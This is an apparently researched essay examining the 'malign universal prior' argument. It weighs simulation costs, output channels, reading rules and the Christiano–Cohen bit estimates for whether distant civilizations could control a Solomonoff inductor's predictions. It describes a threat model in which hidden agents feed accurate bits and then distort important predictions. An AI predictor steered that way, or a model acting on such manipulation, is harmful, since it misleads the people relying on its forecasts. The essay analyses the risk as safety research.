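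Bostrom's estimate is far lower because it covers simulating only what people experience. A human brain performs perhaps 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second. Supplying its senses takes only about 10^8 bits per second, so most of the computation goes to simulating the brains. Bostrom puts the whole mental history of humankind at roughly 10^33 to 10^36 operations. The planet-sized computer could do that in a second using at most about a millionth of its power. *response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano's story from the debate with Cohen, involves simulating "astronomical numbers of civilizations". The supercluster budget covers 10^57 histories by Bostrom's estimate, but only seven or eight centuries of one Earth at neutrino resolution. The civilization in the story must therefore be running simulations much closer to Bostrom's kind, unless its physics allows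 more computation than ours.

Vazza also tested whether the coarse Earth simulation could run in a universe with different physical constants. A computer program drew a million imaginary universes, varying each of six constants, including the speed of light and the strength of gravity, over 40 orders of magnitude. Vazza kept those in which someone could run the simulation at least as fast as real time on the local equivalent of one gigawatt. Some passed, though their constants differ from ours by orders of magnitude.

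The exercise assumes that our equations hold everywhere and that intelligent life can arise with any values of the constants. It therefore shows that a simulation could in theory take few resources, but not how often anyone would exist to run one. For universes with entirely different laws, Vazza thinks no estimate is possible. Christiano's argument mostly concerns universes of that kind, so Vazza's result is strong evidence about civilizations under physics like ours but weak evidence about the rest.

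### Producing one sensor's record

Suppose a camera's record contains a billion bits, and the civilization already has a statistical model of such records that uses a million operations to produce each bit. Producing the whole record then takes 10^15 operations. These numbers are invented, but the total could be a trillion times larger and still be tiny. The table compares this method with the other options.

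| What the civilization simulates | Operations | Relative to 3 × 10^59 (one planet-sized computer) | Relative to 10^93 (one supercluster) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Our universe to date, exactly | 10^120 | 3 × 10^60 times the budget | 10^27 times the budget |
| A century of the Earth, neutrino resolution | 1.3 × 10^92 | 4 × 10^32 times the budget | 13% |
| The same, with steps of 10^-20 seconds | 5 × 10^80 | 2 × 10^21 times the budget | 5 × 10^-13 |
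| All human experience | up to 10^36 | 3 × 10^-24 | 10^-57 |
| One record of a billion bits, from a ready-made model | 10^15 | 3 × 10^-45 | 10^-78 |

The totals for a century and for the single record are illustrative calculations from the figures above. The poorer civilization has enough computing power for only the last two options, which would take very little of either civilization's computing power. The main question is therefore whether a simulation that uses so little computing can produce an accurate enough record.

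### What errors cost

If the intended model gave probability q to a bit the sensor recorded, and the civilization's output gave it probability p, the civilization's excess loss on that bit is log₂(q/p). These losses add up over the record, and each bit of excess loss halves the civilization's weight relative to the intended model.

Only the difference between the civilization's prediction losses and the intended model's matters. Electronic noise in a camera, for example, may be so random that no program can predict it. If a hundred million bits of the record are pure noise, the intended model loses a hundred million bits guessing them. A civilization that gives the noise the right probabilities loses the same amount, so the losses cancel and it doesn't have to know how each random event turned out.

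Errors about anything the intended model does predict add up quickly. For example, an excess loss of one bit per million over a record of 10^9 bits would total 1,000 bits, which would divide the civilization's relative weight by 2^1000, or about 10^301. To keep the total below ten bits, the civilization would have to keep the excess below one bit per hundred million.

The cancellation also depends on the civilization having access to randomness. If the physics of its universe uses the program's random input, the inhabitants can copy that randomness into their output, and each possible pattern of noise gets its proper share of the weight. In a fully deterministic universe, they can only write different records in different places.

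If a deterministic civilization spent the whole supercluster budget on writing billion-bit records, at one operation per bit, it could write about 10^84 different records. That is enough to cover every pattern of about 279 noisy bits, but a single million-pixel photograph with one noisy bit per pixel has a million. The program that reads the output could instead add the randomness, using probabilities that the civilization supplies, but this would make the program longer.

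A civilization can divide its expected computation by s, at a loss of log₂ s bits, by making the attempt 1/s as often. A less accurate simulation that also divides the computation by s is therefore worth using only if its errors lose fewer than log₂ s bits. Replacing a century simulated at neutrino resolution with Bostrom's kind of simulation divides the computation by about 10^56, so the errors must lose fewer than about 186 bits. Over a billion-bit record, that limits the excess loss to about one bit in every five million.

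The rule doesn't apply when a single attempt needs more computation than the civilization has, because making the attempt less often reduces only the average amount used. The planet-sized computer couldn't simulate a century at neutrino resolution, so its owners would have to accept the errors of a less demanding method or give up.

### Shortcuts that fool people

Bostrom's low estimate of the computing required depends on techniques for keeping simulated people from noticing anything odd. The simulators can leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior and compress distant stars into a few visible properties. When somebody looks through a microscope, the simulators can invent what that person sees. If an error occurs, they can edit the memories of anyone who noticed it, or go back a few seconds and try again.

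Bostrom (2025) makes the same point against Vazza in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, arguing that a convincing simulation never has to be complete. Edge and Brown (2026) also object to Vazza's approach in *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, their commentary on *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*. They argue that only experience needs simulating, and that the physics can appear when somebody asks for it. Vazza had argued that once many people did experiments, keeping their experiences consistent would soon become about as demanding as simulating the planet. Edge and Brown reply that this assumes what Vazza needs to prove.

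Bostrom, Edge and Brown have the stronger argument when the aim is to convince people. Reproducing an inductor's observations is harder. The inductor is outside the simulation, so the simulators can't edit its memory, and it already has the record. Of all the pictures that would look right to a person, only one matches the camera's bits. The simulators also can't correct a mistake, because they receive no signal from the target that they made one.

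Some of the shortcuts still work. A civilization can leave out anything that never affects the record, such as the Earth's core when the sensor is a camera in a car park. Vazza's neutrino test applies fully to a target whose record includes data from a neutrino detector, but hardly at all to one that records only what that camera sees. Since a civilization can choose its targets, it would do better to choose inductors with crude sensors and short records.

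Inventing details is riskier. Suppose the camera films a tree. If random quantum events decided where each leaf grew, the intended model can only assign probabilities to the pattern, so a civilization that invents leaves with the right probabilities loses nothing relative to that model. If the laws of the target's universe determine every leaf, the intended model computes them all correctly, while the civilization loses bits on each leaf it invents. Plausible inventions are therefore much more useful against targets in universes with real randomness.

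Computers make this worse. Bostrom treats them as an exception even for human observers, because people design them to turn unobserved microscopic events into results that anyone can check. A simulation may therefore have to include their individual logic elements. If the record contains a 256-bit hash (a digital fingerprint) of a large file stored elsewhere, one wrong bit in the file changes about half of the hash. In a deterministic universe the intended model gets the hash right without extra bits, but a civilization that doesn't know the exact file loses about 256 bits. Four such hashes would do as much damage as the error of one bit per million in the earlier illustration.

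*Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation* (2012) considered what physicists might notice if our universe ran on a cubic grid. The grid would alter the behaviour of the most energetic cosmic rays, but better simulation methods would hide most of the other signs. Bostrom adds that very intelligent simulators would be unlikely to use such a crude method. However, an inductor can penalize biases that a physicist would never detect, because even a very slight bias adds up over a long record. If each bit of a record is really a fair coin flip and the civilization's output gives one side a probability of 50.1%, the excess loss is about 2.9 millionths of a bit per flip, or nearly 2,900 bits over 10^9 flips.

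A civilization could look for such biases by simulating a small sample of targets in detail and comparing the results with those of its low-compute model. Only the sample would require the more intensive computation. This helps with errors that recur across targets, such as badly calibrated noise, but it can't supply facts peculiar to one history, such as the contents of a particular file.

If most of what a low-compute simulation leaves out is random, a good statistical model of the target may be enough, and running it takes almost no computation. But if the target's universe is deterministic and its record is full of historical detail, the civilization has to reproduce that history exactly. No civilization living under physics like ours would have enough computing power to do this for a universe as large as ours.

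### Running many simulations and reusing them

The discussion so far has assumed that the civilization runs one simulation for each target. Wei Dai proposed running many more, in a comment quoted in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. Dai imagines that the civilization and its target live in universes with the same laws of physics but possibly different starting conditions. The civilization runs a trillion simulations of the target's planet in parallel, each something like a full-scale physical copy with hidden machines that can interfere at important moments.

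Building copies out of matter avoids part of Vazza's objection, because a real planet follows the laws of physics without anyone encoding its particles in a computer. A supercluster also has more than enough matter. Going by Sandberg and colleagues' estimates, a trillion Earth-mass planets would take about 1.5 millionths of its planets and other condensed matter, and a trillion suns to go with them would take less than a thousandth of the mass of its stars. However, the copies would reproduce the target's record only if the civilization could also reproduce the exact conditions that produced it.

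Dai argues that each copy should have about the same weight as the real planet. A program for the real planet must contain the laws of physics, the starting conditions of its universe and directions to the planet. A program for a copy must contain the same laws, the starting conditions of the civilization's universe and directions to the copy. If the two programs are similar in length, a trillion copies together far outweigh the original.

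Wyeth rejected a similar claim in the discussion below the post, replying that a civilization running a trillion simulations of someone certainly doesn't get a trillion times the weight it would get from running one.

The reason lies in the directions. Let K be the length of the program that computes the civilization's universe, and let d_i be the length of the extra instructions that locate copy number i. The combined weight of N copies is

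2^(−K) × (2^(−d_1) + 2^(−d_2) + … + 2^(−d_N)).

The machine has to detect where each set of directions ends, so no complete set can also be the beginning of another. Kraft's inequality then implies that the sum in brackets can't exceed 1. If all N copies are equally easy to find, each needs at least log₂ N bits of directions. For a trillion copies, that is about 40 bits each, which divides each copy's weight by about a trillion. Together, the trillion copies have no more weight than a single copy that needs no directions.

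Extra copies do help if each of them is hard to find. Suppose there are 10^24 equally simple places where a program might look. These are the possibilities:

| Arrangement | Simulations needed | Bits lost on directions |
|---|---|---|
| One copy in an ordinary place | 1 | 80 |
| A trillion copies in ordinary places | 10^12 | 40 |
| One copy in a place that 10 bits can single out | 1 | 10 |

Dai's comparison applies to the first two rows. The real planet is in an ordinary place in its own universe, so a trillion copies in equally ordinary places would outweigh it by a factor of a trillion. Wyeth's reply applies to a civilization whose one copy is already easy to find. Because the civilization can choose where to put its output, it would usually gain more by picking a simple location than by running more simulations. In this example, running a trillion simulations gains 40 bits but takes a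 trillion times the computing, while choosing the better location gains 70 bits with no extra computing.

Even when more copies of a record would help, the civilization needs to run the simulation only once, because it can then write the same bits in as many places as it likes. If the simulation takes 10^36 operations and each copy of a billion-bit record takes 10^9, a trillion copies add 10^21 operations, while a trillion separate simulations would take 10^48.

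Dai also suggests a way to save computing over time. A simulation is no longer useful once the civilization has interfered with it and the real target has seen that the interference did not occur in its own world. The civilization can stop the altered simulation after a while and use the freed computing to start another from an untouched simulation of the target.

Suppose the civilization simulates a century and interferes once a year, each time in a fresh copy. If every altered copy ran to the end of the century, it would have to compute about 5,050 simulated years in total. If it stopped each copy after a month, it would compute about 108 years, which is 98% less, and most of that would be the untouched simulation. It has to store the state of the untouched simulation at each branching point, which takes 1.65 × 10^51 bits for an Earth at neutrino resolution. Physical copies would be less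 convenient, since the civilization would have to rebuild a planet in the right state every time.

The computing saved by reuse doesn't establish Dai's conclusion that the simulations' combined weight needn't fall as the target keeps observing a world in which nobody interferes. The civilization can run its altered copies one after another, but Kraft's inequality limits the combined weight of all the copies it will ever make. As Wyeth points out, a program that predicts interference has to specify when it happens. If the civilization divides its weight equally among a thousand moments, half of the weight is gone once 500 of them have passed without interference. Wyeth expects the target to learn that nobody is going to interfere, but only slowly, because important moments that are simple to describe take a long time to become rare.

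## The cost of building an output channel

Once a civilization has computed a record, it has to put the record where a short program would read it. Any program that computes the civilization's universe also needs a reading rule that specifies where to read, when to begin, and which states to print as 1 or 0. Since the civilization can't choose the rule, it can only arrange its universe so that some short rules would print the record.

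A good channel has a short reading rule, which keeps the program's weight high. The civilization must also be able to set every bit, and the rule must print nothing until the civilization takes control, because the record has to match from its first bit.

In Conway's Game of Life, a dead cell comes alive when exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell survives if two or three are. A reading rule might check one cell every thousand steps and print 1 if it is alive. To write a 1, the civilization's machinery must leave the right number of live neighbours around that cell one step before the reading. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu suggests controlling cells near the pattern that started the universe, because they are easier to specify than distant ones. Printing a cell's state is also simpler than printing its opposite, so the civilization should use a live cell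 for 1.

Some short rules make useless channels. One of Xu's examples is whether the total number of live cells is odd or even. A change to one cell anywhere flips the answer, so the civilization would have to keep track of the entire universe.

Even a single cell needs protection. Nothing in the Game of Life travels faster than one cell per step, so a cell's state after N steps depends only on a square 2N + 1 cells wide. If the rule reads the cell at every step for a billion steps, that square contains about 4 × 10^18 cells. The civilization has to block or allow for anything that might cross the square and disturb the cell, though it doesn't have to fill the square with machinery. Reading every thousandth step gives the machinery more time between bits, but makes the square's area a million times larger for the same number of readings.

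### What different channels would use up

Christiano's story from the debate with Cohen mentions several kinds of channel. It doesn't say what they would take to build, but the way each one works shows which resources it needs:

| Channel | Main resources | If the record is ten times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Unprecedented high-energy experiments | Energy for each event, and an accelerator | Ten times the energy, same accelerator |
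| Very large structures | Matter, and energy to move it | Ten times the matter, or the same matter rearranged for ten times as long |
| One physically special location | A small territory, and energy to control it | Ten times as long in control |
| Vast numbers of cameras | Matter for the cameras | Same number of cameras, ten times the running time |
| Making one pattern the most common | Matter to store the copies | Ten times the matter for each copy |

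In the high-energy case, the civilization produces events more violent than any in nature and encodes each bit by varying some detail of them, such as the frequency of a photon. Suppose each bit takes one event at the Planck energy, the scale at which physicists expect gravity to matter for single particles. That is about 2 × 10^9 joules per bit, or 2 × 10^18 joules for a billion bits. Even if only a trillionth of the accelerator's energy went into the events, the total would equal about an hour and a half of the Sun's output.

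If a rule reads the most energetic events in all of history, the civilization would also have to prevent anyone from ever producing a more energetic event for some other purpose. It could do nothing about events in regions it can't reach.

Christiano's example of a large structure is a pattern of star-sized clumps of matter. With one clump per bit, a billion-bit record would need a billion clumps. A civilization with one star could not build this, but the clumps would have less than a millionth of the mass of a supercluster's stars, by the estimates of Sandberg and colleagues. Time would limit moving them more than energy would. Accelerating a star like the Sun to ten kilometres per second takes about as much energy as it radiates in 8,000 years, and at that speed it needs 30,000 years to travel one light year.

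The special location might be a point where the value of some physical field corresponds to a key cell in the machine that computes the universe. Christiano imagines applying "tons of energy" to control it. Nobody can estimate how much energy that would take without knowing the physics, but an example from Xu shows roughly what a more ordinary location would require. In it, a program starts reading in the year 2100 and every hour prints 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there isn't.

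Xu points out that this rule is too complicated to have much weight, but the energy and time needed to use it are easy to estimate. The block weighs about 7.9 tonnes, and launching it off the Moon takes at least 22 billion joules. A random-looking record of a billion bits would need about 250 million launches. Those launches would together use as much energy as the Sun gives off in 15 billionths of a second, but at one bit an hour the record would take 114,000 years to send.

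Cameras also take little material. Christiano suggests a quadrillion, which at a kilogram each would use up an asteroid about ten kilometres across. If all the cameras are equally easy to find, the civilization gains at most 50 bits over using a single camera in an equally ordinary place. It could also redesign the cameras so that more reading rules would extract their data correctly.

To make its record the most common pattern, the civilization has to produce more copies of it than nature or its own economy produces of any other pattern the reading rule would count. Storing 10^30 copies of a billion-bit record, at a thousand silicon atoms per bit, would take about eight billionths of the Earth's mass. But the patterns in crystals and empty space repeat on a much larger scale, so the reading rule would have to exclude such monotonous patterns, which makes it longer.

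### How cheap is "extremely cheap"?

Christiano expects a civilization to use many channels because so many are "extremely cheap". In the original 2016 post, he argued that a civilization would give up little control over its universe, since it only has to influence the few regions that are simplest to specify. He added that people might come to treat these places as almost sacred. Xu likewise argues that very small regions may provide most of the available influence, because a program's weight falls exponentially with its length.

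How many places the civilization would have to control depends on how many usable reading rules there are of each length. If there were one at every length, the ten shortest would hold 99.9% of the weight. But the number of possible rules can double with every added bit. If the number of usable rules also doubled, the rules of each length would have the same combined weight, and the civilization would have to control more and more places for each equal gain.

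Neither Christiano nor Xu estimates how much energy, matter or time any channel would take. Christiano calls the machinery "likely incredibly complex". That complexity doesn't lengthen the program, but the inhabitants still have to build the machinery. The illustrations above support Christiano for a civilization that has settled a galaxy, at least under physics like ours. They leave out what the civilization would otherwise have done with the places it reserves, which could matter more than the energy.

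The civilization can also use each channel for only one record. Once a rule has started printing one target's record, the civilization can't restart it with another's, so each new record needs a different place, starting time or encoding.

### When the reading starts

The simplest way to read a Game of Life cell is to start at step zero. Living things appear much later, so by the time anyone can control the cell, this rule has already output a long string unrelated to the target. Similarly, most of our universe lies outside the region humanity could ever affect, so most of the simple places to read may be out of reach. Xu calls this the objection from inaccessible channels.

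Christiano replies that the intended model also has to specify when to start reading, because a camera on Earth doesn't exist at the beginning of time either. Xu adds that a late start needn't make a program much longer if the number of the starting step is easy to describe.

The civilization has an advantage because it can choose when its output starts. Suppose a program computes our universe in steps of one Planck time, about 5.4 × 10^-44 seconds. Specifying the nanosecond when somebody switches on a camera today takes about 88 bits, unless the program has some simpler way to recognize the event. A civilization could instead wait for step 10^70, which has a much shorter description and arrives after about 17 billion billion years.

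The civilization needs a step that is simple to specify and falls within its lifetime, and it has to keep its machinery working until then. Step 10^100 is simple to specify, but it comes about 30,000 times later than the point when Sandberg and colleagues' supercluster civilization would run out of energy.

Alternatively, the program could watch a particular place and start printing only after a certain trigger pattern appears there. The civilization could then think for as long as it liked before producing the pattern. A commenter suggested this after doubting that a civilization would get enough time to think, and the idea made the argument more plausible to them. In Christiano's story, the inhabitants likewise force a physical feature to produce a simple starting sequence that had never occurred in history.

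The trigger has to be easy to describe but unlikely to occur by chance. In a random stream, a given sequence of k bits appears about once every 2^k positions. If the program checks 10^60 positions before the civilization is ready, a safe trigger must be more than 200 bits long. An arbitrary 200-bit sequence would add about 200 bits to the program, more than it takes to specify the camera's starting time. But pulses that count out the first fifteen prime numbers form a sequence of over 300 bits, and short code can recognize them. Sending the pulses takes almost no resources. The civilization also has to guard the place, because anyone else who sent the same pulses would start the program too early.

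Cohen doubted that such programs would have much weight. Cohen argued that most simple machines containing life would start printing long before life appeared, because they would need complicated instructions to recognize when intelligent beings had arrived. A trigger avoids most of this complexity because the program only has to recognize the pulses.

A trigger only partly answers nostalgebraist's objection in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* about slow nested simulations. With a trigger, the channel is still unused when the inhabitants begin, but they can't watch the target's reaction first, so they have to reason about the target to decide what to write.

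### Channels that are too fast

A rule that reads a cell at every step is simpler than one that waits between readings. Xu calls channels that are read at every step "speedy channels". A civilization living in the Game of Life could hardly simulate a target fast enough to produce a new bit of the record at every step, but Xu argues that it can finish the simulation first, store the record, and then play it back at one bit per step.

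Fast playback may be impossible. Xu acknowledges that it may be impossible to build a machine that can set a cell to an arbitrary state at every step, and that limits such as the speed of light may rule out some channels in our universe. The civilization would then use the simplest channel it can control, which would require a slightly longer program. If the program read the channel once per Planck time, the civilization would have to write about 2 × 10^43 bits per second. If it read once every 10^40 steps, the civilization would have to write one bit about every half a millisecond. Ordinary electronics can do that, and a billion bits would take about six days.

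### Can the inhabitants know what they are writing to?

Cohen's main objection is that the inhabitants cannot find out which features of their universe affect the output. Cohen pictures the program as a Turing machine, a simple computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. The inhabitants and everything around them exist on its work tapes. The machine writes its output on a separate tape that it never reads, so that tape cannot influence the inhabitants or give them evidence about its contents.

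Cohen gives an example with 80 output instructions, each of which might write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. There are 3^80 combinations, or about 2^127, and all of them produce the same universe on the work tapes. If every combination is equally likely, the inhabitants can't learn from physics which one applies to them. For every machine that prints 1 in some situation, an equally likely machine prints 0. A place that looks special from the inside is no more likely to affect the output than any other, so the inhabitants would only be guessing if they built a beacon there.

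Cohen then argues that influencing the output would require the inhabitants to alter things that people value. Their efforts matter most if their program already has a lot of weight, so they might as well assume that it does. In that case, it is probably one of the simplest programs that print its output. If the output came from a simple part of their universe, a much shorter program could have produced it. The inhabitants should therefore expect the output to depend on the most complex features of their world, including their own society. If only one inhabitant in a thousand cared about the prior, the others would probably not let that person reshape society to influence it.

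If Cohen is right, the costs in the table are irrelevant, because the civilization would have to give up part of its way of life instead of some energy and a few remote places. But a corner of the universe can be easy to locate while its contents are hard to compute. If a civilization writes a camera record there, a program can't produce the record by computing that corner alone, because the record depends on everything the civilization did. Cohen's argument also assumes that the machine has already been printing the right output, whereas Christiano was describing rules that haven't started to print.

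Christiano agreed that the inhabitants can't tell which symbol the machine prints for which event, but thought this did little harm. Suppose they want a target that has seen the string x to expect a 1 next. They send x followed by 1, using photons of one frequency for 1 and another for 0. A program that reads the two frequencies the other way round prints the opposite of every bit in x. The target's observations rule it out immediately, before it can predict the wrong next bit, so the civilization only wastes that channel. The uncertainty halves the weight of the civilization's programs, but Christiano pointed out that it halves the intended model's weight too.

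According to Christiano, the inhabitants also don't have to find out which machine is theirs. The same people exist in many programs that compute the same universe and differ only in the rule for reading output from it. Anything the inhabitants write appears in all of those programs at once, and they succeed if enough of the programs print the record. They can ignore the vast majority of reading rules, which they can't control, and try to satisfy many of the rest at once.

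Cohen presented a theorem that if nobody can learn the value of some quantity, an intelligent agent can't guess it better, on average, than its probability distribution allows. Christiano accepted the theorem but denied that it ruled out influencing the prior, because the civilization only has to do better than someone who built a camera without thinking about the prior.

Christiano's main reply is that a rule that reads a camera is more complex than rules a civilization could exploit. None of Cohen's 3^80 machines reads a camera, because that takes many additional instructions. If our physics were the Game of Life, a camera's data would be the magnetization of part of a hard drive, spread over an irregular and moving set of cells. A rule that reads one fixed cell is far simpler. In Christiano's made-up figures, one reading rule in 2^1000 picks out a particular camera, and one in 2^600 picks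 out the highest-energy events. Christiano challenged Cohen to describe a rule that prints a camera's bits and is at least as simple as any rule a civilization could exploit.

Christiano saw one disadvantage for the civilization. It lives later than the camera's makers, in a bigger and busier world, where many more things fit a rule such as "find something interesting and read it". He thought this mattered little, because the civilization would probably still have an overwhelming advantage if it devoted a larger share of its universe to channels than the target's universe devotes to cameras, and did so for a larger share of its history.

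The first of these conditions is easy to meet. Suppose the only cameras in the target's universe are ten billion on one planet, each weighing 100 grams. A civilization in a universe of the same mass would need only a million tonnes of equipment to match the cameras' share of the total mass. If 10^20 planets each had that many cameras, the civilization would need equipment with about 5% of the mass of the Sun.

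The second could be much harder for a civilization that lasts a long time. People have had cameras for about two centuries, roughly one part in 70 million of the universe's history so far. If the supercluster civilization's history lasts 5.7 × 10^44 years, the same share is about 8 × 10^36 years. The civilization would have to maintain its channels for all that time, unless it could rely on a few starting times that short programs tend to use.

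Cohen eventually conceded that if the inhabitants write a particular thousand-bit string somewhere, their output becomes slightly more likely to contain that string, because the output is probably simple to describe given their world. Cohen still thought this gave them only very limited and imprecise control. Christiano never saw how the theorem implied that the inhabitants would have no influence, and suspected that he and Cohen were misunderstanding each other.

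Christiano and Cohen later considered programs that scan many universes for beacons that look deliberately built. Cohen agreed that this could make the program a good deal shorter, since the inhabitants would no longer have to guess which place the program reads. But if they put up several beacons, the program would need instructions for choosing between or combining them, and for turning their physical form into bits. Christiano still expected such a program to be simpler than one that looked directly for important predictions. Cohen thought the two would be close in complexity.

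Neither of them worked out how the weight is distributed among reading rules, even for the Game of Life. Someone could start by fixing one Game of Life program and listing all of the about two billion reading rules of up to 30 bits. The list would show how many of the shortest rules read places a civilization could control. It couldn't show how much weight goes to rules that read a camera, because those are far too long to list.

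## How much of the prediction the effort would control

Once a civilization's programs print a target's record, they share the prediction with every other program that prints it. The civilization's share is r/(1 + r), where r is its odds, the weight of its programs divided by the weight of all these rivals. The rivals include the intended model and any programs that other civilizations control.

Suppose the rivals give the next bit a 20% chance of being 1, and all the civilization's programs print 1. If r is 1/9, the civilization holds a tenth of the weight and raises the inductor's prediction from 20% to 28%. If r is 9, it raises the prediction to 92%.

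If the civilization's programs are b bits shorter than their rivals in total, r is 2^b:

| Lead over the rivals, in bits | Odds r | Share of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| −30 | one to a billion | 0.0000001% |
| −10 | 1/1,024 | 0.1% |
| −3 | 1/8 | 11% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 8 | 89% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 99.9% |
| 30 | a billion to one | 99.9999999% |

The share of a prediction that a civilization would control goes from 11% to 89% within six bits. The published estimates are uncertain by tens of bits, so they mostly imply that it would control either almost all of the prediction or almost none of it.

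### What the civilization saves by aiming

The importance saving comes from copying only the records behind important decisions. On the coin-flip reading of the prior, the civilization uses some of its program's random input to select a target, and selecting from a shorter list takes fewer bits. The intended model doesn't get this saving, because locating a camera takes the same number of bits whether or not anything important depends on it.

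Christiano illustrated the arithmetic by supposing that one string in a quadrillion is important to influence, which saves the civilization log₂ 10^15, or about 50 bits. He did not mean the fraction as an estimate of how many strings matter. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu guesses that aiming only at inductors with a suitable machine saves 20 to 30 bits and that aiming only at important decisions saves another 10, for a total of 30 to 40. The difference of 10 to 20 bits between Xu's total and Christiano's changes r by a factor of between a thousand and a million.

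The civilization still has to divide its weight among the N remaining targets. If it divides the weight equally, each target loses about log₂ N bits. Suppose there are 10^25 sensor records, and one in 10^15 is important. Each record would lose 83 bits if the weight were divided among all of them, but only 33 if it were divided among the 10^10 important ones. The civilization could also give half its weight to one especially valuable target. That target would lose only one bit, and each of the others would lose one bit more than if they had shared all the weight.

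A critic objected that if predicting some string is so useful, there must be a simple reason why, and that reason should give a short way to compute the string without any civilization. Christiano replied that a camera a robot uses to make decisions is more important than other places on Earth but no simpler to locate. He agreed, though, that everything depends on the simplest way to pick out important strings.

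*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that a civilization can't work out who uses the prior. If that is right, there is no saving.

Christiano's original post used the saving to argue that civilizations probably make up the largest part of the prior. Let q be the distribution of the records people feed into the prior in every place where they use it for an important decision, weighted by importance. On average, no distribution predicts these records better than q. If civilizations in simple universes print samples from q, their weight relative to their rivals' can only grow as the records get longer, on average over those places.

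Christiano guessed that such civilizations start with more than a millionth or a billionth of the prior, counting only programs that do something interesting, which is a penalty of at most about 20 to 30 bits. A competing program would have to be about as simple and also concentrate on important records. The intended model seems far too long to qualify. In the made-up figures Christiano used with Cohen, a rule that reads a particular camera is 400 bits longer than one that reads the highest-energy events.

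### A program that aims without a civilization

Cohen proposed a competitor that does qualify, a program that samples strings from the same prior but keeps only those that look like data behind important decisions. This program achieves the whole importance saving and contains no civilization planning to distort its output.

Christiano objected that the direct program has to contain a description of the prior, written in the prior's own language. Even a simple interpreter for a programming language tends to be much longer than the simplest universes that can be written in it. Cohen answered that a civilization faces the same overhead, because its universe must be capable of general computation before anyone in it can calculate anything. Cohen didn't write out the direct program, but expected it to be fairly short because the idea is simple to describe.

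The civilization and the direct program both need bits to select the target from a list of important records, so those bits cancel. Cohen concluded that the length of the directions to the camera doesn't matter here. Christiano similarly concluded that civilizations control every important prediction if a channel they control has more weight than the direct program. If the channel has less weight, they might take over a few predictions, but only a tiny fraction unless the two weights are very close.

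Cohen then estimated the bits that each part of the plan requires. The ranges show where Cohen thought there was an even chance that the estimate would end up after an hour of careful work:

| What has to be specified | Estimate, in bits | Range |
|---|---|---|
| A civilization emerges | 18 | 10–50 |
| The program's output has not yet begun | 18 | 10–30 |
| The civilization makes a good guess about the channel | 40, later 25 | 18–150, later 15–60 |
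| It decides to output the importance-weighted prior | 15 | 8–35 |
| It decides to distort a prediction | 5 | 1–12 |
| Total for the civilization | 96, later 81 | |
| Direct program | 30 | 18–100 |

Cohen lowered the estimate for the channel after Christiano suggested thinking of it as the simplest one that an advanced civilization could control with modest resources. This reduced the gap between the civilization and the direct program from 66 bits to 51. At 51 bits, the civilization controls about one part in two quadrillion of the prediction, so it would gain practically nothing by distorting its output.

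The civilization's total is 44 bits at the low ends of the ranges and 187 at the high ends, using the later figures for the channel. Depending on where the direct program falls in its range, the civilization could be from 56 bits ahead to 169 bits behind. Such extremes are unlikely, though Cohen thought the ranges were fairly correlated. But even with the low figure in every row, the civilization would be 14 bits behind a direct program of 30 bits, and its share would be about 0.006%. On Cohen's figures, civilizations can win only if the direct program is a good deal longer than Cohen expected.

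Xu had earlier tried to estimate the length of a civilization's program by counting bytes of code. The shortest programs for Conway's Game of Life are about four to six bytes long, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life might take eight, and a rule for reading a cell might take two. Xu rounded the total to 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and suggested a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. Cohen's estimates for the same parts add up to only 61 bits, but they leave out the bits any program needs to do more than print zeros. This omission lowers the estimate for the direct program equally, so only the differences between Cohen's figures are meaningful.

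The size of the observation record alone is little help in estimating r. Xu compared the 16 bytes with at least a megabyte of information in the observations, which seems to leave plenty of room for a civilization in any program that fits them. However, the intended model computes the observations without listing them, so it may be far shorter than a megabyte.

### Civilizations that never distort

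Cohen's rows for the two decisions add up to 20 bits, which means about one civilization in a million tries to manipulate anybody. Christiano found this surprisingly low but not indefensible, and said the fraction depends on how many resources the influence takes.

A civilization considering an attempt can leave these 20 bits out of its calculation, because its universe will contain the attempt if it goes ahead. Its total falls from 81 bits to 61, which is 31 bits more than the direct program's, so it would still control only about one part in two billion of the prediction. It also can't count on the full weight Cohen gives to the emergence of a civilization, because that figure covers every universe in which one emerges.

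The five bits for the decision to distort come from Cohen's view that 31 out of 32 civilizations that try to control their output would be trying to survive. These civilizations would believe that somebody is running their universe and will stop running it if it prints a wrong bit, so they would go on printing accurate predictions.

If Cohen is right, these civilizations are rivals too, because their programs fit the record just as well. When all the civilizations are equally simple, the ones that distort control at most 1/32 of the prediction (about 3%), however far they are ahead of the direct program. A particular civilization could exceed this limit if the target's machine gave its universe a much shorter description than the others' universes.

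### Searching for messages

Christiano thought Cohen had compared the wrong programs. The direct program searches many universes for important decisions, while Cohen's civilization has to arise in one universe and guess how the program will read it. He thought the fair comparison was with a program that searches many universes for some pattern that a civilization could engineer. Such a program replaces the rows for emergence, timing and the channel. It also mostly removes the row for deciding to output the importance-weighted prior, since the people who make such patterns are usually trying to influence the prior.

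Christiano expected this search to take fewer bits than the direct program, but Cohen tentatively guessed that the two were within 8 to 15 bits of each other. Cohen also pointed out that a narrower category isn't necessarily harder to describe. For example, a program that looks for prime numbers is probably simpler than one that looks for numbers with fewer than six factors, even though every prime has fewer than six.

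A difference of this size determines who controls the prediction. If every civilization that left a message also distorted its output, and the search for messages were 15 bits shorter than the direct program, the civilizations would control 99.997% of the prediction. If the search were 15 bits longer, they would control 0.003%. Cohen had put the civilizations 51 bits behind, so accepting Christiano's comparison matters more than adjusting any single row of the table, though neither of them wrote either search program.

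### Cheaper directions, extra physics

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth compares the civilization's program with the intended model. The intended model must specify the laws of the target's universe and the location of one observer in it. The civilization's program must also specify a second set of laws, so it has to save bits elsewhere to compete.

Wyeth initially rejected the argument because the civilization also has to locate the right planet. Wyeth later changed position because the civilization cares only about decision-makers, so it needs no extra bits for most of the location. The Solomonoff prior doesn't assume that its user is a thinking being. The observations could come from inside a star or from a cloud of dust, so the intended model needs bits to specify a robot's sensor instead.

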